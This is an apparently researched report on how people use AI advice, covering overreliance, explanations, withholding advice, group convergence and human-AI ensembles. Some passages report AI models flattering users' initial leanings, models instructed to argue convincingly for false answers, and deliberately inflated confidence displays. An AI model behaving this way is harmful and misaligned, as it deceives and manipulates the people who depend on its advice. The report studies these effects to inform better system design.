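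### Advice before or after the person's own answer

Showing advice from the start saves time, but it can anchor people to a wrong answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

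Those radiologists could see the suggestion before committing to an answer. In the seven clinical studies described earlier, clinicians answered first, and they kept 64% to 91% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. But in five of the seven studies, they adopted less than half of the correct advice. The tasks and AI systems differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that answering first reduces overreliance and increases underreliance. That is worthwhile with a weak AI but not with a strong one, where underreliance leads to what Campagner and colleagues call the dominance trap.

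With a chatbot, the person's first answer can also change the advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people discussed 30 kinds of decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's initial leaning. An organisation that wants a first answer should therefore collect it on a separate form and have the model make its recommendation before the person shares their view with it. It could do this for a random sample of cases, which is enough to measure *k* and *a* without doubling everyone's work.

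### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure can raise both *k* and *a*, but only if the AI is less confident on the cases it gets wrong. In the studies by Shi and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, the models were often no less confident on those cases. Raees and Papangelis report that showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on how well people used its advice. Language models can also express doubt in words, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an answer when the model does so in the first person. But if the model hedges equally on right and wrong answers, this only replaces overreliance with underreliance.

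Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried the opposite and made the advice look more certain than it was. They trained a model on records of how people had responded to advice, to predict when people would change their answers and by how much. They then searched for the distortion of the confidence figure that would make people's final answers most accurate. Their formula multiplies the log-odds of the AI's favoured answer by one number and adds another. If both numbers were 1, the screen would show a true confidence of 60% as 80%, and 90% as 96%.

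The distortion worked. Among British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with exaggerated confidence on a task about dating paintings, and 1.7 points higher on one about recognising cities. The gain across British and American participants was statistically significant. On the paintings, the advice was right about 90% of the time and people alone about 64%, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more would have helped. (The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants.)

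Exaggerating an AI's confidence misleads the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept this ethical objection and write that the method is not suitable for practical use. A physician who sees 80% when the true figure is 60% may skip a test that the patient needs, and then has to answer for the decision. The exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive. Participants in the experiment couldn't notice it because they never learned which advice had been wrong, but staff who used such a system every day might notice and stop believing the figures. Where an AI is much better than its users, a hospital can tell them so or openly delegate those cases to the AI, instead of exaggerating its confidence.

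### Explanations that people can check

Early studies did not show whether explaining an AI's advice helps people judge it better, as many researchers hoped it would. People given explanations were more accurate than people working alone, but the AI was far more accurate than the people, so the explanations could have raised accuracy simply by persuading them to accept all of its advice.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing items on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the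 time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. On all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy.

The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so people were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people who saw explanations did better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its errors were easy to spot.

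Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining only the AI's top answer when it was confident, and its top two answers when it was not. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was not confident, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI's answer helps only if the person can work out the right one.

To account for such results, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer, whether or not it describes how the AI reached that answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds. By contrast, highlighted praise in a film review shows why the AI called the review positive, but a person still has to read the rest to know whether the reviewer liked the film.

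If people can check every answer, even a poor AI is useful. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone could accept the correct answers from an AI that is right 10% of the time, solve the other cases unaided, and be right 82% of the time. Sometimes checking works in only one direction. For example, finding a route through a maze proves that there is a way out, but finding that one route is blocked does not prove that there is none.

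Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's advice. In 24 it did not. The person and AI showed no synergy in 21 of these, and in the other three they did, but people did as well without the explanation. In the remaining five results, the explanation allowed checking and there was synergy. The pattern is striking, but sorting published results is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

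Later evidence mostly fits. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory inspectors and radiologists did better when a heatmap accompanied the AI's score. Although a heatmap describes what influenced the AI, it also shows a radiologist where to look for a lesion, which makes a positive finding quicker to check. For language models, *Is That Clear?* cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. A buyer should therefore ask for something a user can check, such as the passage in the patient's record that supports a recommendation.

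### Prompts that make people think first

People may not check advice even when they can. *Cognitive forcing* interrupts them, for instance by requiring them to name an alternative diagnosis or say why the AI might be wrong before accepting its answer. The method comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier research in which such prompts reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. People found the most effective prompts the most frustrating, so an organisation may remove them after a satisfaction survey.

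Raees and Papangelis also count cognitive forcing among the few measures that helped, along with getting a second opinion. An organisation still needs to check for underreliance, since prompting people to consider only why the AI might be wrong could make them reject good advice too. Prompts also take time, and people may learn to click through them if they appear in every case. It makes sense to keep them for cases where a mistake would be serious and the person has a way to find it.

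### Showing advice on only some cases

An AI does not have to give advice on every case. The best evidence for withholding some advice comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026). They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They compared the radiologists' estimates with the average judgement of five specialists.

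The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, so they did take the AI into account. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their errors by 4%. An ideal combination of the radiologists' estimates and the AI's would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

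The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The advice made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that there was no disease.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave their own reading and the AI's prediction. The correct method is to multiply the odds of disease from the radiologist's own reading by the strength of the AI's evidence. The radiologists acted as if they first raised their own odds to the power 0.88 and the AI's evidence to the power 0.26, where the correct power is 1 for both. Suppose a radiologist sees a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by nine. The correct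 estimate is then 69%, but a radiologist with these weights would say 34%. Giving the AI's evidence too little weight would, by itself, only have reduced the benefit of advice. The study's model reproduced the harm on uncertain cases only with the added assumption that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most patients would be best left either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. The combination would be best for many more patients if radiologists correctly weighed the AI's advice against their own assessment. A hospital that must keep a radiologist on every case could hide the AI's uncertain predictions, but it would have to make clear to radiologists that a blank screen means "no advice", not "no disease".

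The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, so a hospital would have to find out where its own system's advice does harm. Radiologists also differ, and 48% of those in the experiment improved with advice. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would improve, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a later finding that people gain more if they judge their own accuracy well, a form of metaknowledge.

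### Feedback, and fluent wrong answers

Language models make the problem harder because they can argue for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four experiments with questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. In the first, 123 students answered alone and then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's since-retired GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. Depending on the student's group, it defended the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

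The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about the question they had been least sure of. Students whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row still adopted its answer 61% of the time in that conversation, even though they rated the adviser unreliable. Across all groups, the model was no less persuasive when it argued for a false answer (82%) than for a true one (76%).

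Later experiments found that people needed feedback to tell a good adviser from a bad one. With feedback, participants followed an adviser with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the first 38% of the time and the second 48%. Conversation was also much more persuasive than a bare statement of the model's answer.

These models were instructed to mislead, unlike an ordinary assistant, whose advice can help on balance. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a model's analysis. But some changed their minds because the wording made one detail or one bad outcome stand out. Jones and colleagues' finding that people without feedback cannot judge an adviser by how well it argues also applies to ordinary assistants.

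Feedback does not always help. The quiz players learned which AI agent to believe, but the people in the delegation study by Fügener and colleagues did not improve. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every item, and explanations still made people accept wrong advice on two of the three tasks. Familiarity with the AI's output probably helps less than feedback does. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 example X-rays with the AI's output before the experiment, and the advice still did not help them on average.

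When outcomes take months to arrive, an organisation can train people on old cases with known outcomes. These cases should include plenty of the AI's errors, especially convincing ones, and people should make their final decision before they see the outcome. The organisation can then test people on separate cases to see whether both *k* and *a* have risen, or whether people have only become more or less willing to accept advice.

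### Signs of failure in the logs

An operator can find some problems in the system's records without running an experiment. The simplest measure is how often the final decision matches the AI's answer. In the running example, the radiologist and the AI agree on 70 of 100 scans before any advice. A radiologist who then settled every disagreement correctly would match the AI on 90. One who matches it on 99 is accepting nearly all its advice, including wrong advice on scans the radiologist would have read correctly alone. But matching on 90 does not prove good judgement, because a radiologist who accepted the AI's answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements at random would also match it on 90.

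| Sign in the logs | Likely problem | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| People accept nearly all advice | Overreliance, or an AI so accurate that people add little | Their decisions on old cases that the AI got wrong |
| People accept confident and doubtful advice equally often | They ignore the confidence figure, or it tells them nothing | Whether the AI is less confident when it is wrong |
| Overall accuracy rises after a change, but accuracy on the AI's errors does not | People accept more advice but judge it no better | *k* and *a* before and after the change |
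| Most overrides turn out to be wrong | Underreliance | Whether people know how accurate the AI is on those cases |
| People decide faster than they could read the evidence | Nobody is checking | How often people open the source or image |

Changes over time are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists for several years after the introduction of an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Among those who disagreed with it most, the disagreement rate fell from about 65% in the first year to 30% two years later, then rose to about 50% by year five. These radiologists may have disagreed less because they had stopped thinking for themselves or because they had learned when the AI was right, and only data on patients' outcomes can distinguish the two.

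The logs also don't record advice that people get elsewhere. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people make forecasts with advice labelled as coming from a company's AI and from a personal assistant. When people had both, they gave weight to each and kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate. An override in a company's logs may therefore reflect another chatbot's opinion instead of the employee's own knowledge, and the company would have to ask the employee to find out.

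## How shared AI advice makes people's judgements alike

When an organisation gives many people the same AI, each of them may become more accurate while their judgements become more alike. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021), people with AI advice classified images more accurately than people without it, but their answers were more similar and contained less unique human knowledge. In simulations, groups of advised people were "far less effective" than groups of unaided people.

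Participants had the AI for a single session of about an hour, and the experiment did not test what they could do without it afterwards, so the finding is not evidence that they lost skill. Someone who accepts the AI's answer "briard" for a photograph of a monkey dog may still be able to tell the two breeds apart, but a group vote no longer benefits from that knowledge.

Alok Gupta, one of the four researchers, has since described a broader problem. According to *Beware the Borgs* (2025), Purdue University's report on one of his lectures, relying on AI can erode the insights people gain from experience and undermine innovation. That may be true, but an hour of classifying photographs can't show whether insights erode over years, and the experiment didn't measure innovation.

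### Why a group needs people to make different mistakes

In a made-up example, eleven people vote on whether a scan is suspicious. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is then right on 92% of scans, because six or more people are seldom wrong about the same scan.

Now all eleven get advice from an AI that is also right on 70% of scans and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. The eleven respond to the advice at the average rates used earlier (*k* = 0.80, *a* = 0.34).

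| | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One person, advised | 80% | 56% | 73% |
| Eleven people, unaided | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Eleven people, advised | 99% | 66% | 89% |

The AI's advice raises each person's score by three points but lowers the group's score by three. When the AI is right, its advice adds only seven points to the group's score, because the vote already corrects most individual errors. When the AI is wrong, its advice pushes all eleven people towards the same mistake, and the group's score drops by 26 points.

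How accurate the AI must be therefore depends on whether an individual or a group makes the decision. With these people, advice helps an individual if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, but it helps the group of eleven only if the AI is right at least about 80% of the time.

The damage is worse if wrong advice leaves fewer than half of the people with the right answer, because adding more people then makes the vote less accurate. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants judged ten health-related statements and received deliberately wrong AI advice on five of them. When the wrong advice came with a plausible explanation, the majority switched to the wrong answer on all three statements it had previously judged correctly. A bare verdict of true or false changed none of these majorities, and visibly inconsistent or sparse explanations changed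 one. Three statements are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a large group offers no protection when everyone reads the same convincing mistake.

Averages of numerical estimates depend on differences too. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) explains this with the diversity prediction theorem, which holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − predictive diversity.

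Predictive diversity is the average squared distance between group members' estimates and the group's average estimate. For example, three radiologists estimate the size of a 20 mm tumour, and an AI estimates 24 mm. Each radiologist then moves their estimate halfway towards the AI's.

| | Estimates | Members' average squared error | Predictive diversity | Group's average | Group's squared error |
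|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 15, 20 and 28 mm | 29.7 | 28.7 | 21 mm | 1.0 |
| After advice | 19.5, 22 and 26 mm | 13.4 | 7.2 | 22.5 mm | 6.3 |

The members' average squared error falls by more than half, but diversity falls by even more, so the group's average ends up further from the truth. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* calls this a race between individual accuracy and predictive diversity. As an example of what varied judgement can achieve, it notes that households predicted the inflation surge of 2021–2022 while central bankers and other experts played down the possibility. The households may have been right by luck, so this one episode is weak evidence.

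Giving the AI a lot of weight can be sensible for each person and still be a mistake for the group. A person who is about as accurate as the AI might reasonably weight its estimate and their own equally. If ten people do so and a manager averages their answers, the AI's estimate makes up half of the result, and each person's estimate only a twentieth. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, identifies two limits on the accuracy of advised groups. The AI is overrepresented in the group's average, and individuals may give it too much or too little weight in their own answers.

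### The experiment with 458 people

Fügener and colleagues ran their experiment on August 8, 2019, with 458 people in the United States recruited through Mechanical Turk. *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, by Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, describes the procedure. As in the delegation study, participants chose one of ten classes for each of 100 photographs and earned five cents for each correct answer. They also earned $1 for taking part and another $1 if they estimated their own score to within five images. The AI, an image classifier called Inception v3, again got 77 of the images right.

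The researchers assigned the participants at random to three conditions:

- 146 people worked unaided.
- 160 people saw the class that the AI considered most likely.
- 152 people saw that class and the AI's certainty, on a four-point scale from "uncertain" to "certain".

According to Taudien and colleagues, advice made individuals more accurate but did not improve the accuracy of larger groups. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta later used the same data in their 2025 model for allocating work, and their supplement makes it possible to estimate roughly where the advantage disappears. It gives straight lines that predict accuracy from the AI's score for an image, for groups of one to ten people. The AI's average score was about 0.77, and a line fitted in the standard way gives the average accuracy at the average score. The figures below are reconstructed from those lines and are not results from the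 2021 paper.

| Size of group | Unaided | With AI advice | With AI advice and its certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 76% | 84% | 85% |
| 5 | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| 7 | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| 10 | 87% | 84% | 87% |

Increasing the group from one person to ten adds 19 points without advice, but only 3 with it. Groups with advice are ahead until the group size reaches seven, when unaided groups overtake them. That size is approximate because the supplement rounds its figures to two decimals, which could change each entry by almost a point. The gap at ten people is less than three points, smaller than the phrase "far less effective" suggests. The 2021 simulation may have included larger groups or measured the loss differently.

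The averages understate how badly advice hurt groups on images where the AI was not confident. For an image with an AI score of 0.30, the same lines give about 80% for ten unaided people and 45% for ten advised people. Advice helped groups where the AI was confident. For an image with a score of 0.95, the lines give 89% without advice and 99% with it.

Taudien and colleagues report that showing the AI's certainty reduced the loss of unique human knowledge only slightly, and that people also accepted less of the AI's correct advice. The reconstruction is more encouraging. Groups of ten who saw the certainty match the unaided groups, and individuals lose only about a point compared with plain advice, which is within the rounding error. Showing certainty therefore seems worth testing where an AI's certainty scores are as well calibrated as this one's were.

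### Confidence in shared mistakes

A group can sometimes recover from a bad vote by listening to the members who are most certain. Shared advice makes that harder. Taudien and colleagues analysed how certain the 458 participants were of each answer, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their estimates imply these averages:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 2.96 | 3.52 | 0.56 |
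| With AI advice | 3.23 | 3.63 | 0.40 |
| With AI advice and its certainty | 2.88 | 3.55 | 0.67 |

Advice made people more certain of their answers, especially when they were wrong or the image was one that unaided people found difficult. A colleague's doubt gives others a reason to look again, and advice removed some of that doubt. But when the screen showed how certain the AI was, people's own certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than it did without advice.

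This fix has a drawback for groups. In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025, *As Confidence Aligns*) found that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the confidence the AI displays. If ten people see "90% certain", the confidence behind their ten votes may largely come from that one number. A chair who gives more weight to confident members would count the AI's confidence several times. The experiment by Taudien and colleagues had no group discussion, so how much this matters in a meeting is unknown.

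### When convergence does harm

The experiment tested lay workers who saw advice from a single, now very old, image classifier before answering. Specialists may have more knowledge that the AI lacks, so following its advice could make them disregard more of what they know, but they may also be more likely to keep relying on their own knowledge. The clinicians described earlier, who answered before seeing the advice, kept most of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

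More accurate AI reduces the harm to groups. If the AI in the invented example were right on 95% of scans instead of 70%, the group of eleven advised people would be right on 97%, compared with 92% unaided. Advice would help both the individual and the group. But most of the group's mistakes would be on the 5% of scans the AI got wrong, where members would be least able to correct one another.

Making people's judgements more alike does harm only if someone combines the judgements, or if many people making the same mistake is worse than each making a different one. When a clinic has one radiologist read each scan, AI advice makes the reading more accurate, and there is no second reading to combine it with. A clinic that pays for a second reading expects the second radiologist to catch what the first one missed. If both see the same AI marks before they decide, the second will probably catch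 less, even though each radiologist has become more accurate.

People's judgements can also converge because they have learned something. If half of a committee has not heard that a supplier is bankrupt, an AI that tells them will make the committee's votes more alike and better. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* supports this explanation. The chatbot in this study favoured each person's initial leaning, which should have driven people apart, but their choices still converged. They converged more on the kinds of decision where the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. People who rarely used AI converged less, perhaps because they did not realise that the chatbot was slanting its advice and so did not correct for it.

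A chatbot that adapts to each user therefore doesn't necessarily preserve differences between users. If it preserves them by telling people what they want to hear, the differences are of little use to a group, because a group needs members who know different things and flattery doesn't add to what they know.

### Sameness in ideas and writing

Groups that look for ideas also need variety, because an organisation usually wants the best idea and gains nothing from receiving the same one ten times. Suppose that ten people each have a 10% chance of producing an excellent idea. If their ideas are independent, the chance of at least one excellent idea is 65%. Now suppose that an AI doubles each person's chance to 20%, but the ten proposals are variations on only three ideas. The group's chance drops to 49%, although each person's chance has improved. The group would need at least five separate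 ideas to do better than it did without the AI.

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) offered some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers judged these writers' stories to be more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories were also more similar to one another than those of writers without AI. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) also reports a loss of variety.

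The meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer found that the effect is small across studies. A company that asks three people for a slogan may never notice it, but a publisher, a research funder or the organiser of a competition with thousands of entries has more reason to worry, because even a small pull in one direction affects the whole collection.

*Human AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) offers a theoretical explanation that doesn't depend on users being lazy or having poor judgement. Users have different preferences, but describing them to the AI takes effort, so each user weighs the time spent against how well the result will fit. Someone who asks only for "a friendly farewell message for a colleague" leaves nearly everything to the model and gets something close to what it would write for anyone. That may be good enough for one person, but if a hundred colleagues do the same,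 they will send similar messages.

In this model, training on AI-generated content can make outputs even more alike, and an AI's bias can become society's bias, because a slant that many users accept does not average out. The proposed remedy is to make it easier for users to convey what they want, so that getting a personal result no longer takes much longer than getting a generic one. The result is theoretical and includes no estimate of how far real writing has converged.

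Unlike in the image experiment, an employer can lose variety without anyone making a mistake. Ten competent but nearly identical proposals would all get good marks if judged alone, so an organisation that wants variety has to judge them together.

### When many organisations use the same model

The same arithmetic applies across organisations. Suppose each lender in a city wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, a creditworthy applicant who tries three lenders has a 0.1% chance of being rejected by all three. If all three use the same model and enter the same data, the chance is 10%. Each lender's accuracy is the same in both cases, so none would find the problem by checking its own records.

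Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can also harm the organisations that use it. In their model, firms compete to hire from the same pool of candidates. A common algorithm can be more accurate than each firm's own assessment, and every firm can have good reason to adopt it, yet the firms together may make worse hires than if they had all judged independently. The paper shows that this can happen under certain conditions, not that it happens whenever firms buy from the same supplier.

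Shared models also concentrate rare failures. Suppose fifty hospitals each use an AI system with a 2% chance per year of a serious fault. If the systems fail independently, about one hospital a year has a fault, and it can send its patients to the others. If all fifty use the same system and a fault affects every copy, most years pass without a fault, but about once every fifty years all the hospitals fail together and none can take another's patients. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

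Buying AI from different suppliers only partly protects organisations from making the same errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, models from two competing companies shared more errors with each other than with people. People who judge cases differently from the AI may therefore be the best protection a group of organisations has against a shared fault. The image experiment suggests that this protection weakens if reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own.

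A large difference in accuracy can outweigh the benefit of using different systems. If one model makes far fewer errors than the alternatives, a hospital that chooses a worse one for the sake of variety harms its own patients for a benefit shared by everyone. A regulator or a body that buys for many hospitals can weigh this harm against the benefit better than a single hospital can.

### How to detect convergence

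Individual accuracy may rise even as people's judgements become more alike, so accuracy scores will not reveal the convergence. To detect it, an organisation needs several people to judge the same cases, with some randomly assigned to receive AI advice and the rest to work without it. It also needs to know the correct answers and include enough cases that the AI gets wrong.

The simplest measure is how often two people agree, but it can mislead because it counts shared mistakes as well as shared correct answers. In the invented example, agreement rises from 58% of scans for two unaided people to 63% for two advised people. Looking only at the scans that the AI gets wrong is more informative. On those scans, the chance that two people both make the AI's mistake rises from 9% without advice to 19% with it.

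The same cases show how much unique human knowledge remains after people see the AI's advice. In the example, when the AI is wrong, unaided people are right 70% of the time and advised people 56%, so one-fifth of what people could have added is lost. A hospital can calculate this loss for each type of scan and may find it concentrated in a few types, as it was in the images with low AI scores.

To find out whether the loss matters, the organisation can simulate groups from the records. For each case, it draws, say, five people from one condition and checks whether their most common answer is right. It repeats this many times, does the same for the other condition, and then tries other group sizes, always using the same size in both conditions. If individuals with advice are right more often than those without it, but groups with advice are right less often than groups without it, the organisation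 has the problem that Fügener and colleagues describe.

For numerical estimates, the organisation can record each person's error, the error of the group's average and the spread of the estimates. A narrower spread is harmless if the group's average also moves closer to the truth. For ideas or text, judges who don't know which set used AI can group similar items and count the distinct ones. Both sets should come from the same brief and the same number of people, because a narrow brief produces similar proposals with or without AI.

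An organisation that has already given everyone the AI can still withhold the advice on a random sample of cases and compare how often colleagues agree with and without it. Otherwise, it can only check whether colleagues agree more than they did before the AI arrived, and training or new guidelines could also explain a change.

### Personalised advice as a remedy

Fügener and colleagues propose personalising the advice so that people no longer see the same recommendations on the same cases. In Discovery at Carlson's *Smarts, Artificial and Human*, Gupta explains that the system would track a person's decisions, learn where its advice falls short for that person, and adjust how much advice it gives. Taudien and colleagues report that personalised advice worked well at every group size they tested.

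The earlier condition for when advice beats an unaided person shows how such a rule could work. At the average rates, advice helps if the AI's odds of being right are more than 0.59 times the person's. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of scans of dense breast tissue, which gives odds of 1.5. A radiologist who is right on 85% of them has odds of 5.7, so the ratio is 0.26 and the system should not advise. A colleague who is right on 55% has odds of 1.2, so the ratio is 1.2 and the system should advise. The group then gets the first radiologist's judgement without the AI's influence, while the second radiologist still gets help.

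A rule designed for individuals gives too much advice to a group. In Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta (2022), in *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making*, a theoretical model and numerical experiments show that wrong advice does more harm, relative to the good that correct advice does, as a group grows. Larger groups should therefore see less advice. The lines fitted to the 2019 data show how quickly the threshold could rise:

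| Size of group | Lowest AI score at which advice helps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 |

These thresholds are also reconstructions, specific to those images and participants. Walzner and colleagues tested their own rule, which takes into account both the person and the size of the group, in another image-classification experiment. The rule reduced the harm from wrong advice and made the groups more accurate.

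The evidence for personalised advice is promising but narrow. It comes from one circle of researchers and from image classification, where the correct answers are known and one person can judge a hundred cases in an hour. A hospital would need a record of each radiologist's unaided accuracy on each type of scan, which takes time to build and becomes outdated as people learn. New staff would have no record. The hospital would also have to explain to a radiologist who missed a cancer why the system had hidden a correct warning. Withholding advice according to the AI's score and the size of the group requires no personal records, so it is easier to try first.

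Another option is to leave the advice alone and correct the average afterwards. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* does this for forecasts, using the estimates people made before they saw the AI's. In the tumour example, the average was 21 mm before advice and 22.5 mm after it. If the three radiologists and the AI deserve equal weight, the best combination is 21.75 mm, halfway between the two averages, so the correction moves the final average back towards the initial one. If people had given the AI too little weight, the correction would move the average further from the initial one. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected forecast was at least as accurate as the advised group, the unaided group and the AI alone, and often more accurate.

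Giving people several AI advisers may do little to restore variety if the advisers make the same mistakes. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that combining opinions works best when their errors are unrelated, and that conformity can let a majority view dominate a decision. People also tend to evaluate the opinions and choose one, although this rarely beats a simple average. Three models that make the same mistake could therefore persuade people more strongly than one, while adding little information. A manager who wants to use several models should first check how often they are wrong on the same cases.

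## Collecting judgements independently and combining them

An organisation can avoid the problems of AI advice by having the person and the AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer, and combining the two answers with a fixed rule. A radiologist then never has to work out when to believe the AI. Radiologists who vote as a group also keep their differing errors, which make the vote useful. The INSEAD working paper *Human and AI Ensembles* argues that combining separate answers can help even when neither the person nor the AI is clearly more accurate and neither is good enough alone.

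If the radiologist would recall a patient and the AI would not, there has to be a rule for choosing between them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, point out that tossing a coin gives exactly the average of the two accuracies, which is 75% for a radiologist at 70% and an AI at 80%. A better rule needs more information, such as each party's confidence, its past record or a third opinion. Confidence has been a weak guide in the studies so far. Guo and colleagues also argue that if the two parties' errors overlap too much, no rule based only on their answers and confidence can beat the better party. Their formula for how much overlap is too much is accurate only when both parties are close to guessing, so a hospital could not use it as a cut-off.

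### How the hybrid confirmation tree works

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, use a third opinion, but only where it is needed:

1. One person and the AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing either answer, and that person's answer is final.

At least one person has therefore reached every final answer unaided. For a yes-or-no question, let *h* be each person's chance of being right and *p* the AI's. If all their errors are unrelated,

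accuracy = *hp* + *h*²(1 − *p*) + (1 − *h*)*ph*.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, and the AI and the second person are right. If each radiologist is right on 70% of scans and the AI on 80%, the terms are 56%, 9.8% and 16.8%, which add up to 82.6%. The first radiologist and the AI disagree on 38% of scans, so the hospital pays for an average of 1.38 readings per scan. A majority vote of three radiologists, with the third called in only when the first two disagree, would be right on 78.4% of scans and take an average of 2.42 readings.

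The formula also shows when the tree achieves synergy. It beats a single person whenever the AI is right more than half the time, but it beats the AI only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of the person's odds. If radiologists are right 70% of the time, the AI must be right less than about 84% of the time for the tree to beat it.

Errors in real data are related, which makes synergy harder to achieve. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It was also more accurate than groups of 15. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, including the rearrest data, where the AI's lead over people was small.

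An organisation can also choose which kind of error the tree makes by changing how suspicious a scan must be before the AI calls it positive. If the AI called every scan positive, a single radiologist could trigger a recall, and clearing a patient would take two. If it called every scan negative, a recall would take two radiologists. A screening programme trying to avoid missed cancers would therefore set a lower threshold, while an investor trying to avoid bad purchases would set a higher one. In every dataset, at least one threshold produced both more correct positives and fewer false alarms than the majority vote.

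### How the tree compares with AI advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI advice on ten datasets. These contain over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people about skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, online reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and rearrest. To test the tree, they paired people who had judged the same case unaided and worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided.

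The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.3. A simple average of the ten gains is lower, at about 3.4 points, perhaps because 62% of the cases come from the rearrest study, where the gain was large. The interval included zero in four datasets. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, although the lowest rate in the supplementary figures is 20%, for expert endoscopists.

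The gain comes from how each method settles disagreements:

| When the person and the AI disagree | Final answer right, with AI advice | Final answer right, with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

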